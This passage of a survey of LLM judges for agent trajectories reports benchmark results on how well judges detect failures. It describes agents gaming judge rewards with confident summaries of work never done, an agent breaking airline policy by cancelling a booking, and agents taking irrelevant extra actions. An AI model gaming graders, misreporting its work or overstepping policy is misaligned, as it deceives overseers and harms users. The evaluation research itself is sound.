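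It is less clear that varied prompts helped the judge generalise. Fine-tuning alone, which used the varied prompts and chat data, reached only 87.7%, while DPO applied directly to the standard model reached 91.8%. The biggest improvement was on reasoning, from 87.5% to 98.8%, and the training data included many step-by-step mathematics solutions. RewardBench also uses the pairwise format that the judge trained on, so it doesn't test a change of format, which hurt Prometheus most.

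Singh and colleagues tested generality more directly, with questions that have known answers. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On the mathematics questions, the weak models solved 17% to 26% at the first attempt and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model. The researchers then fine-tuned three judges on answers from one group, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both, and measured

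FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

where J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' answers and the subscript of Acc shows whose answers it judges. On the mathematics questions this was negative for every judge and training method. That alone could mean that strong models' mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. But training on strong models' answers consistently raised accuracy on those answers, so the mismatch between training and test data was also to blame.

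Judges generalised more easily from strong models' answers to weak models' answers than the other way round. On weak models' answers, they did nearly as well as judges trained on those answers, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers made its accuracy more even across old and new answers. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training, so a judge updated for new models may still be less accurate on new tasks.

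How developers phrase the training task may also matter. *VerifyMAS* (2026) trains models to find the cause of a failure in a system of several agents. On TRAIL, a dataset collected by other researchers, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to go straight from the record to the answer did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training the model to verify hypotheses about the failure improved its results. This training may have transferred because checking a claim against a record is much the same task across datasets.

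Another option is to accept that a fine-tuned judge is narrow and detect when it is likely to be unreliable. Huang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had increased each judge's confidence in its output, then sent the half of cases with the smallest increase to GPT-4. Averaged over four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's score from 69.7 to 77.5, compared with 78.9 when GPT-4 judged every case. Gan and colleagues instead had their 4-billion-parameter judge label cases from an unseen domain, then used a filtered set of those labels to adapt it to that domain without any existing training labels.

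### Agent judges: new agents and new benchmarks

The judges in most of these studies assessed written answers, but *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested transfer with agents and varied the agent and the benchmark separately. Its judge, Precog-RM, is a small network that predicts whether an attempt succeeded. A text encoder with fixed weights turns each action and environment response into a vector, and the trained network condenses the sequence of vectors into a single vector, z.

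For every new task, Precog-RM needs some attempts with known outcomes, usually four successes and four failures. It averages the vectors of the successes to get c_pass and those of the failures to get c_fail. The score of another attempt depends on which average is closer:

p(pass) = exp(−d(z, c_pass)) / [exp(−d(z, c_pass)) + exp(−d(z, c_fail))]

where d is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The network's weights don't change when it meets a new task.

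The researchers used three benchmarks: τ²-bench for customer service, BFCLv3 for calling software functions, and AgentClinic for simulated medical diagnosis. Three agent models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, made 50 attempts at each task. The researchers kept only tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and set aside a third of the tasks for testing.

Transfer to an unseen agent worked fairly well. A network trained on one agent's attempts had an average AUROC of 0.795 on the other agents, and training on two agents raised this to 0.835 on the third. When the training data included the tested agent, it was about 0.86. The second agent added no new tasks, so the improvement came from more varied behaviour in the training data.

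Transfer to an unseen benchmark failed.

| Precog-RM's training data | τ²-bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested benchmark only | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| One other benchmark | 0.763–0.796 | 0.745–0.777 | 0.617–0.619 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

A network with random weights beat every network trained only on other benchmarks. It can score well above chance because the text encoder's vectors already contain useful information, and random weights preserve much of it. Training on a different benchmark discarded information that the new one needed. All these networks had the same few labelled attempts from each new task, so those labels did not make up for the lost information. But training on several benchmarks that included the target reduced accuracy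 very little, as the row for all three shows.

Gill and colleagues also used transfer between agents to reduce the computation needed for training. They trained Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench's retail tasks, stopping attempts early when Precog-RM was confident and using its prediction as the reward. They started from labelled attempts by a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B. With a confidence threshold of 80%, training used 47.3% less computation. The agent's success rate rose from 20.8% to 31.9%, compared with 35.0% when every attempt ran to completion and received its true reward. The prediction errors were tolerable given the computation saved, but they reduced the agent's improvement by about a fifth.

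### Safety judges across datasets

A safety judge decides whether an agent's behaviour was dangerous, which leaves more room for disagreement about labels. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training such a judge. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a language model's weights. The paper's own method, also called TRACE, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, about 8.5 million for an 8-billion-parameter model. One part of this judge compresses the agent's trajectory into 16 vectors, and another reads the full trajectory with those vectors and gives the verdict.

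The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. ASSEBench contains 2,293 human-annotated records of agents in many settings, and R-Judge contains 569 human-annotated records. Pre-Ex-Bench is synthetic. A generator writes harmless trajectories and inserts risks into them, and the judge must spot the danger before the agent acts.

Judges trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, whether they were trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with TRACE. Hong and colleagues think the two datasets have similar trajectories and risks, so this was not a hard test. On Pre-Ex-Bench, the judge trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost much of its accuracy, and the TRACE judge lost less. When judges were trained on Pre-Ex-Bench and tested on ASSEBench, ordinary fine-tuning produced a judge that gave the same verdict nearly every time, while the TRACE judge still worked but made errors.

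This was hard to predict from scores on the home dataset, Pre-Ex-Bench, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.5% and TRACE scored 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute TRACE's advantage to the compressed evidence. But TRACE also changes far fewer weights, which could preserve more of the original model's abilities, and the transfer experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Some errors on ASSEBench illustrate how a judge can rely on shortcuts. In one trajectory, a tool's output shows that a bottle labelled as blood pressure pills contains diabetes pills, but the agent still directs the user to that bottle. In another, the agent refuses to automate hate speech in one half of its answer and explains how to do it in the other half. The ordinary fine-tuned judge classifies both trajectories as safe. Matching a label or finding a refusal may often give the right answer in the training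 data, but neither makes a trajectory safe.

### A whole domain held out

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an unfamiliar domain. The researchers started with correct trajectories from reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. To make a faulty version, they altered one step and had a language model continue from there. The alteration might be a wrong tool parameter, a pointless loop, or a signal that the task was already finished, which the agent then ignored. Because they chose which step to alter, they knew both the correct verdict and where the error began. The dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them faulty.

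One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on every domain except embodied AI, then tested it on embodied AI. Detection was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faulty and correct trajectories. For localisation, the judge had to name the exact step and describe the error in words close enough to the reference.

| Training | Detection (macro-F1) | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.9% | 11.5% |
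| Four other domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

When trained only on the other domains, the judge achieved about 94% of the improvement in detection that it would have achieved with embodied AI included, but only about 65% of the improvement in localisation. Detecting that something has gone wrong seems to require less familiarity with the domain than finding the step where it happened.

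However, the same procedure created the errors in all five domains. In every domain, half the trajectories were faulty, the three types of fault were equally common, and the output format was the same. A judge could learn to recognise how a language model continues a trajectory after a deliberate alteration, and that skill would work just as well in the held-out domain. Liu and colleagues had people check 500 of the labels, and the checkers agreed with 96.2% of the verdicts. But a judge could still learn this shortcut from correct labels, and the experiment contains no errors that agents made on their own.

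### Why some transfers hold

How similar two domains sound is a poor guide to whether a judge will transfer between them. Customer service on τ²-bench and function calling on BFCLv3 both involve agents making structured calls to software, but Precog-RM did not transfer from one to the other. Mathematics and embodied AI seem much further apart, yet training TrajAD on mathematics helped it detect errors in embodied AI. This comparison is only suggestive because the judges and measures differ, but it fits the other results.

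In the successful transfers, the source of the labels and the typical ways agents failed stayed largely the same. A new agent on τ²-bench still faces the same tools, tasks and checker, so its mistakes look similar to those of earlier agents. TrajAD's held-out domain had the same artificial faults as its other domains. ASSEBench and R-Judge both contain human-labelled records with similar risks. In the unsuccessful transfers, at least one of these conditions changed. Precog-RM faced different tools and a different test of success on a new benchmark, and an ordinary judge fine-tuned on Pre-Ex-Bench's inserted risks was not prepared for the more ambiguous risks in ASSEBench.

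More varied training data helps when it covers what will differ in the new evaluation. Training on more agents improved Precog-RM's accuracy on an unseen agent, but training on more benchmarks barely helped on an unseen benchmark. Nobody has shown how many benchmarks would be enough, and three is a small number for learning what success looks like in general. For now, the dependable remedy in these experiments is to include training data from the target evaluation, which requires labelling it.

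## How accurate are general-purpose judges on agent workflows?

A team with no labelled trajectories can prompt a large model to act as a judge instead of training one. The accuracy of such judges varies widely between workflows. In tests published in 2026, the best of them matched human verdicts on 91% of phone trajectories and had a balanced accuracy of 81% on a set of difficult desktop tasks. On customer-service conversations, a judge built on a small model passed about 90% of failed attempts.

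### Judging a plan of tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges assess an agent's plan for using software tools. Each of its 3,808 records has a request from one of 15 business domains, 8 to 19 available tools, and a reference answer that lists the 2 to 5 calls the request needs, in order. The agent writes its own list of calls, and the judge scores that list without seeing any results from the tools.

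The records are synthetic, and every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer about values and goals, but the reference answer stays the same. The calls in a task depend on one another in one of six ways. In linear tasks, the calls form a single chain. Fan-out tasks split into independent branches, and in fan-in tasks, several independent calls feed a final one. Diamond tasks split and rejoin, optional-enrichment tasks include branches that may not be needed, and loop-like tasks repeat steps.

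A program compares the agent's list with the reference and gives it four scores from 0 to 1:

- *Tool selection* is 1 − (missing tools + extra tools)/(expected tools), or 0 if the result is negative.
- *Parameter structure* gives each call 1 if its argument names match the reference, 0.5 if it only adds extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the tool is not in the reference. The score is the average over the agent's calls.
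- *Sequence accuracy* is the share of positions in the reference where the agent calls the same tool.
- *Query coverage* is the share of expected tools that the agent calls, ignoring extras.

A language-model judge gives each of the same four qualities a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its *alignment* with the program is the average of 1 − |p − ℓ|, where p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's.

In one record, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 looks unusual. The reference sequence checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the results. The agent checks the amount before the time, which works just as well because neither check depends on the other. The program scores the agent's sequence 0.33 because only the third step is in the same position as in the reference. The judge, QwQ-32B, scores it 1, which is arguably the better verdict. The judge and the program agree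 on the other three scores, so the judge's alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1)/4, or 83%.

The table averages alignment over five agents, built on models ranging from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4. The last row is a hypothetical judge that gives everything full marks. Because its ℓ is always 1, its alignment equals the program's average score for the agents, which the paper reports separately. Small differences between the other rows and this one may only reflect how the paper averages its records.

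| Judge | Easy, with reference | Hard, with reference | Easy, no reference | Hard, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 80.8% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 90.7% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 78.0% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.3% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 82.7% | 90.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5% | 80.9% | 89.6% | 77.9% |
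| Full marks for everything | 88.9% | 75.5% | 88.9% | 75.5% |

Average alignment fell by 8.0 points from easy to hard requests with a reference, and by 11.9 points without one. On hard requests without a reference, the six judges scored within 2 points of one another, whatever their size. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling at 77–82%, but the level depends on the agent. The judges scored 69–73% on SmolLM3-3B's calls and 83–85% on those of Llama 3.3 70B.

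The last row of the table suggests an explanation. Without a reference, no judge beat a baseline of always giving full marks by more than about 2 points on easy requests or 4 points on hard ones. The prompt for this condition made full marks the default, and the judges mostly gave them. When the researchers changed the default to 0.5, alignment on hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two smallest agents, but by 1 point or less for the other three. They conclude that the difficulty of the task causes most of the ceiling on alignment. In other words, the judges found few of the errors, so their alignment depended mainly on how many errors the agents made. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one, since they tended to miss the same errors.

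Giving the judges the reference raised alignment on hard requests for every judge except Gemini. Across all three levels, though, it lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini's by 3.9. Most of Gemini's loss was in sequence accuracy, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. In one example, a user asked for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature, but the agent's plan left out the shelf life. Gemini scored the sequence 0.5 without the reference but 1 with it, on the grounds that the remaining steps were in a logical order.

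Verma and colleagues think that such judges anchor on the reference instead of checking the plan. When they gave Gemini the reference from a different record, its alignment on medium and hard requests was identical to its alignment with the correct reference. If Gemini had been comparing the plan closely with the reference, the wrong reference should have lowered its alignment sharply. Its alignment seems to have depended more on the presence of a reference, or on the accompanying change of prompt, than on the reference's content.

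Rubrics had an uneven effect. Asking Qwen3-32B to score the four qualities separately, instead of giving a free-form assessment, raised its alignment on Llama 3.3 70B's calls by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the same change raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Turning on QwQ-32B's step-by-step reasoning changed alignment by at most 0.3 points.

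Dependency structure made a difference mainly for fan-out tasks. With a reference, average alignment was 92.8% on these tasks and between 84.1% and 86.6% on the other five structures. Verma and colleagues suggest that a judge can check parallel branches one at a time but has to track dependencies when branches merge. That can't be the whole explanation, because linear tasks have no branches to merge and still averaged only 84.8%.

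The reference is also uncertain. Three language models reviewed 198 sets of rewritten requests, and all three agreed in only 76.8% of them that the hard version still called for the original tools. In the remaining cases, a judge may have been right to disagree with the reference. A human reviewer who could see the program's scores for 120 hard records agreed with 92.7% of them overall but with only 82.5% of the parameter scores, mostly because the program penalised extra arguments that the tool allowed. Every judge's alignment fell when the reviewer's corrections were used as the reference. QwQ-32B dropped from 82.9% to 74.3% and lost its lead to GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 79.4%.

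Some of the difference between judges given a reference answer therefore comes from how literally they read it. The results without a reference answer are more relevant to most deployed agents, which have no stored answer. In those results, using a larger judge did not solve the problem of vague requests.

### Judging long desktop recordings

AgentHorizon gives the judge a record of what happened on the screen instead of a plan. To build it, Lù and colleagues had annotators write pairs of closely related instructions that differ in a requirement affecting success, then record themselves carrying out both. Each recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other.

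The 425 pairs produced 850 failures, and reviewers confirmed that none of these recordings satisfied the swapped instruction. The researchers removed 327 of the 850 candidate successes because they could not resolve doubts about them. That left 1,373 items from 112 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux.

This method produces failures that look like competent work. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful. To do well, a judge must find the detail that conflicts with the request. The method does not produce the loops, crashes and gradual drift common when agents fail, so the error rates may not apply to those failures.

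Three open models each judged every item eight times to separate hard items from easy ones. An item went into the hard set if at most 18 of its 24 verdicts were correct. The hard set has 528 items, the easy set has 683, and the other 162 are for developing judges.

The researchers ran judges in two ways. A direct judge receives a single request containing every action and a reduced screenshot of every step. An agentic judge works inside a coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and chooses which files and screenshots to open. The table shows some of the results.

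| Judge | Method | Hard set: successes accepted | Hard set: failures rejected | Hard set: balanced accuracy | Easy set: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
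| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Direct | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge on the hard set, but it rejected more than a quarter of the successes. Accuracy on the easy set did not reliably predict accuracy on the hard set. With tools, Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easy set, but 31 points lower on the hard set. Some decline between the sets is expected, since the hard set consists of items that other models got wrong.

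Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the hard set by 12.3 points. They made almost no difference to Gemini's, and they lowered Qwen's by 7.2 points and Gemma's by 13.3. One possible reason is that an agentic judge can stop examining the recording too soon. On average, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, Qwen 6, and Gemma only 1, the minimum the prompt required. As direct judges, the same models received a screenshot of every step. But opening more screenshots isn't enough by itself, since Gemini opened about 30 and gained almost nothing.

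An agentic judge's accuracy also depends on the software that runs the model. With the same prompt, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. A published accuracy therefore applies to the model and software together, and changing the software can affect accuracy more than changing the model.

In one of the misjudged recordings, a person working in Trello and Slack updates a project's status and then posts a message to "#all-staff", which reaches the entire organisation. This was correct for the original instruction, but the swapped instruction called for a different channel, so the reference label is a failure with a bad side effect. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the attempt, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. The requested work does appear in the recording, so to reject the attempt a judge also has to check whether the message went to the right people.

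### Length and difficulty

The median recording is 122 steps long in AgentHorizon's hard set and 118 in its easy set, so length does not explain these errors. The hard items may be harder because the conflicting detail is smaller or appears in fewer screenshots.

There is some evidence that judges miss more of a web agent's successes when its trajectories are long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18–48% in the longest third, which includes attempts that reached the step limit. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length is the cause. Longer attempts may come from harder tasks or less capable agents. The judges also used older models,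 including GPT-4o.

This pattern would distort comparisons between agents even if trajectory length is only a proxy for some other cause. A judge that misses successes in long trajectories will underrate an agent that takes many steps to succeed, although it uses the same prompt for every agent.

### Judging progress step by step

A judge can also report how far an agent got before it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. People labelled every step of the agents' trajectories with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it.

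Three GPT-5.6 models answered the same questions after reading a whole trajectory in one request. The researchers could not test models from other companies this way because the requests contained up to 500 megabytes of screenshots. The table gives macro-F1 scores at the highest reasoning setting, with the models ordered from largest to smallest. The human column compares two people who labelled the steps independently. The score for each question covers only the steps where the answer to the previous question was right.

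| Question | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Is it feasible? | 91.6% | 61.9% | 62.0% | 58.9% |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1% | 74.7% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Did the step complete it? | 97.6% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 93.3% |

All three models were nearly as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal. Sol gave the correct final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the second person. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, while the second person's was off by 4.

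The models were much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu lacked the required option. People marked feasibility as "no" 15.3% of the time, and Sol only 5.1%. Raising Sol's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its macro-F1 on completion from 67.8% to 94.3%, but lowered its macro-F1 on feasibility from 67.5% to 61.9%. People also find feasibility harder to judge, since an option may appear to be missing until they open the right submenu. A developer could use these judges to measure how far an agent got, but would have less reason to trust them on whether it stopped because the subgoal was impossible.

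The strong results on completion are consistent with the weaker ones from AgentHorizon, because OSWorld-Pro gives the judge a list of subgoals that people have checked, so the judge doesn't have to work out what the request requires. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge was also given written criteria for scoring phone agents, and it matched people on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 trajectories.

A list of subgoals can also miss part of the problem because it doesn't cover actions the agent should not take. OSWorld-Pro found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal and then continued with irrelevant actions, in some cases for more than 50 steps.

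### Errors that recur

The most consistent weakness of general-purpose judges is that they miss side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested prompted models on 292 web trajectories from AgentRewardBench. The models detected needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84–90%, but scored only 27–34% on side effects. The side-effect scores are imprecise because the trajectories contained just 19 cases.

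AgentHorizon also asked judges to name the type of failure. GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 24.1% of the bad side effects, and no other agentic judge exceeded 12.1%. These figures understate the judges' performance on the main task, because a judge that rejected the attempt but named another type of failure also counts as wrong.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied side effects that break a company's policy, using 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-4.1 mini read each transcript and judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own checker on only 56.2% of conversations.

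Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations, and Im weighted the sample to represent the full set. By this estimate, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. People considered about 43% of the conversations failures, so the judge passed roughly 92% of those failures.

In 11 of the sampled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy did not allow. For example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that cannot be cancelled under the airline's rules, the agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11 conversations, even when Im added the policy document to its prompt.

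I also tried two more capable models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without access to the policy, the strongest judge still passed 6 of the 11 incorrect conversations. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

A simple program caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the database changed with whether the task called for a change. This was partly guaranteed, since Im had defined the cases as those with an unexpected change. The program also agreed with people about task success 76.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. But it is a task-specific checker, because somebody has to specify for each task whether the database should change.

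When a judge cannot see the relevant evidence, it makes errors that a better model cannot fix. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct trajectories. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

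Those figures look like partial success, but the judge had no way to detect the faults. Mohammadi compared each faulty trajectory with the correct one it came from:

Δ = (share of faulty trajectories flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

For these four types, Δ was zero because the judge's input was identical for the faulty and correct versions, so it flagged both equally often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 correct trajectories. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ was 0.69 instead of 1. A judge therefore needs both access to the steps and instructions to check them.

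The step-checking judge had a weakness too, with a Δ of only 0.18 on another type of fault, which adds an invented promise to the reply. The test used a small model and a simple environment, so a larger model might check the reply more carefully.

How much evidence a judge misses by seeing only the last screenshot depends on the workflow. In the phone tests by Wang and colleagues, their simple judge was 80.5–85.5% accurate with only the last screenshot, and giving it up to 48 screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4–7.0 points. On AgentHorizon, a judge given the instruction and the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. A phone task often ends on a screen that shows its result, whereas a wrong shape or recipient in a desktop task may appear only in the middle of the recording.

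The third recurring error is reading instructions too strictly. In one AgentHorizon recording, somebody copies a code repository to their computer, and the instruction names "Documents/repo" as the folder. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the attempt a failure because it thought the copy was in the application's default folder instead. The reference label is a success, and GPT-5.5 agreed with it. Judges have to decide which departures from an instruction matter, and they can rarely tell from the instruction alone.

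GPT-5-mini made similar errors in the phone tests. It sometimes relied too heavily on the last screenshot, so it rejected attempts in which the agent had completed the task and then moved to another screen. It also rejected valid results that took an unfamiliar form and changes that were not visible on the screen.

### Errors that depend on the judge

A judge's underlying model affects whether it tends to be too strict or too lenient. Wang and colleagues tested five judging methods with each model and identified the phone trajectories that at least four methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trajectories were successes judged as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures judged as successes, often because Qwen accepted partly finished work or overlooked a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park. Only 22 trajectories appeared in both groups, so most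 of these errors came from the model and not from an ambiguous task.

The model can also matter more than the judging method. Across six methods and five models, accuracy on the 931 phone trajectories ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Among the four strongest methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%. The simple judge with sampled screenshots was the most accurate method with three of the five models and was never significantly less accurate than a more elaborate one. With GPT-5-mini, it was as accurate as the SPA-Bench judge but used 3,500 tokens per trajectory instead of 21,900.

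AgentHorizon shows the same kind of difference on newer models. With tools, GPT-5.5 was more likely to reject a valid recording than to accept an invalid one, while Claude Opus 4.7 made both errors at about the same rate. The direction of error can change even for one model. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B rejected 24.7% of the successes on the hard set, about four times as many as when it read the recordings directly.

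A team can adjust the balance between precision and recall by combining verdicts. When Wang and colleagues ran all six methods with GPT-5-mini and passed a trajectory if at least three methods did, precision was 90.0% and recall 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. Voting works less well when the judges make the same mistakes, as they did on AgentJudgeBench's hard requests.

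## Why is a good benchmark score no guarantee for a new workflow?

A benchmark score is an average over one collection of trajectories. If a judge agrees with human labellers on 91% of phone trajectories, that figure depends on the tasks in the collection, the agents that attempted them, how often those agents succeeded and what the labellers counted as success. Any of these can differ in a team's own workflow.

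### The same judge at three success rates

Even if a judge's error rates stayed exactly the same, its verdicts could be much less useful on a new workflow. The judge in the running example fails 10% of successes and passes 20% of failures. If b is the base rate, the share of its passes that are real successes is

precision = 0.9b / [0.9b + 0.2(1 − b)]

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts.

| True successes | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision | Share of rejections that are wrong |
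|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (80%) | 720 | 40 | 95% | 33% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 140 | 66% | 5% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 190 | 19% | 0.7% |

A pass always multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, but the odds before the verdict are 4 to 1 in the first row and 1 to 19 in the last. A developer who trained an agent on the passes in the last row would be using about four failures for every success. Rejections become less reliable as more attempts succeed. When 80% of attempts succeed, a third of the ones this judge rejects are successes.

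Base rates can vary this much within one benchmark. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, split AgentRewardBench's trajectories by whether the agent had stopped by itself or run out of steps. The benchmark's experts judged 52.4% of the first group successful and 6.2% of the second. A judge with the example's error rates would have a precision of 83% in the first group and 23% in the second.

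Overall accuracy can hide such a change. The same paper introduces the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks, which was 81% accurate on 140 trajectories labelled by in-house experts and 88% accurate on 106 labelled by outside annotators. But its error rates imply that the share of successful trajectories fell from about 58% in the first set to about 16% in the second, and that its precision fell from about 99% to a little over 60%.

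### Error rates change too

A judge's error rates also vary with the tasks, the agent and the version of the judge's own model. In one comparison, the same agent, Fara-7B, produced two sets of trajectories on tasks from different benchmarks. WebVoyager, an older judge running on GPT-4o, passed 45% of the failed trajectories in the first set and 60% in the second. WebJudge passed 22% and 40%, and the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8%. The labellers also differed between the sets, so the tasks may not explain the whole increase.

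Rosset and colleagues compared agents using the Universal Verifier's verdicts as reference labels. By those labels, the judge supplied with the Online-Mind2Web benchmark passed 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of those by an agent built on GPT-5. A stronger agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot. However, the Universal Verifier rejects about 30% of real successes, and a stronger agent has more successes to reject, so some of the apparent false passes were probably correct.

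The researchers also kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the model that applied them. GPT-5.1 rejected 14% of the successful attempts and passed 12% of the failed ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 28% of the successful attempts and passed none of the failed ones. Accuracy changed little, from 87% to 84%. A team that tested its judge with GPT-5.1 and then switched to GPT-5.2 would reject twice as many successful attempts, even with the same prompts and tasks.

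Using a judge as a training reward can raise its error rate. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, and an attempt that fools the judge earns the same reward as a real success. If the judge wrongly accepts something in a few early attempts, such as a confident summary of work the agent never did, training can make that pattern frequent. The false positive rate the team measured before training will then be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression and doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

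### Conflicting definitions of success

A judge's error rate also depends on whose definition of success the labels follow. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues applied their guidelines to 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and rejected 8. The paper calls this a false positive rate of about 27%, but it is a share of labelled successes rather than of failures. With only 30 trajectories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 44%.

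In one of the eight cases, the task was to open the listing whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress listing whose picture is a phone screenshot. The original experts may have missed this, so the disagreements probably include some labelling mistakes as well as differences in standards.

A disagreement of this size would matter in the running example, which also has 30 successes. Suppose a second team counts 8 of them as failures, and the judge had passed 7 of those 8. With the same verdicts, the judge's precision drops from 66% (27/41) to 49% (20/41), and its false positive rate rises from 20% to 27%.

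Under the team's guidelines, a task is done if a reasonable user would consider it done. An agent can round $5.95 to $6 and still pass, but it fails if it buys a warranty the user didn't request. Other cases are harder to settle, such as whether a restaurant booking made through OpenTable counts when the user asked for Resy. The Universal Verifier also judges the agent's process separately from the outcome, so an agent blocked by a login wall can pass on process and fail on outcome. On the WebTailBench benchmark, the agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome.

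Labels can change with the labelling procedure. The outside annotators judged each trajectory once on their own and again after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the successes under the first labels and 35% under the second. One annotator described having given too much credit to work that looked plausible, and the verifier's explanations pointed out real mistakes. But some annotators may also have deferred to the verifier, and it is hard to tell those changes from real corrections.

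### Strong models and specialist judgments

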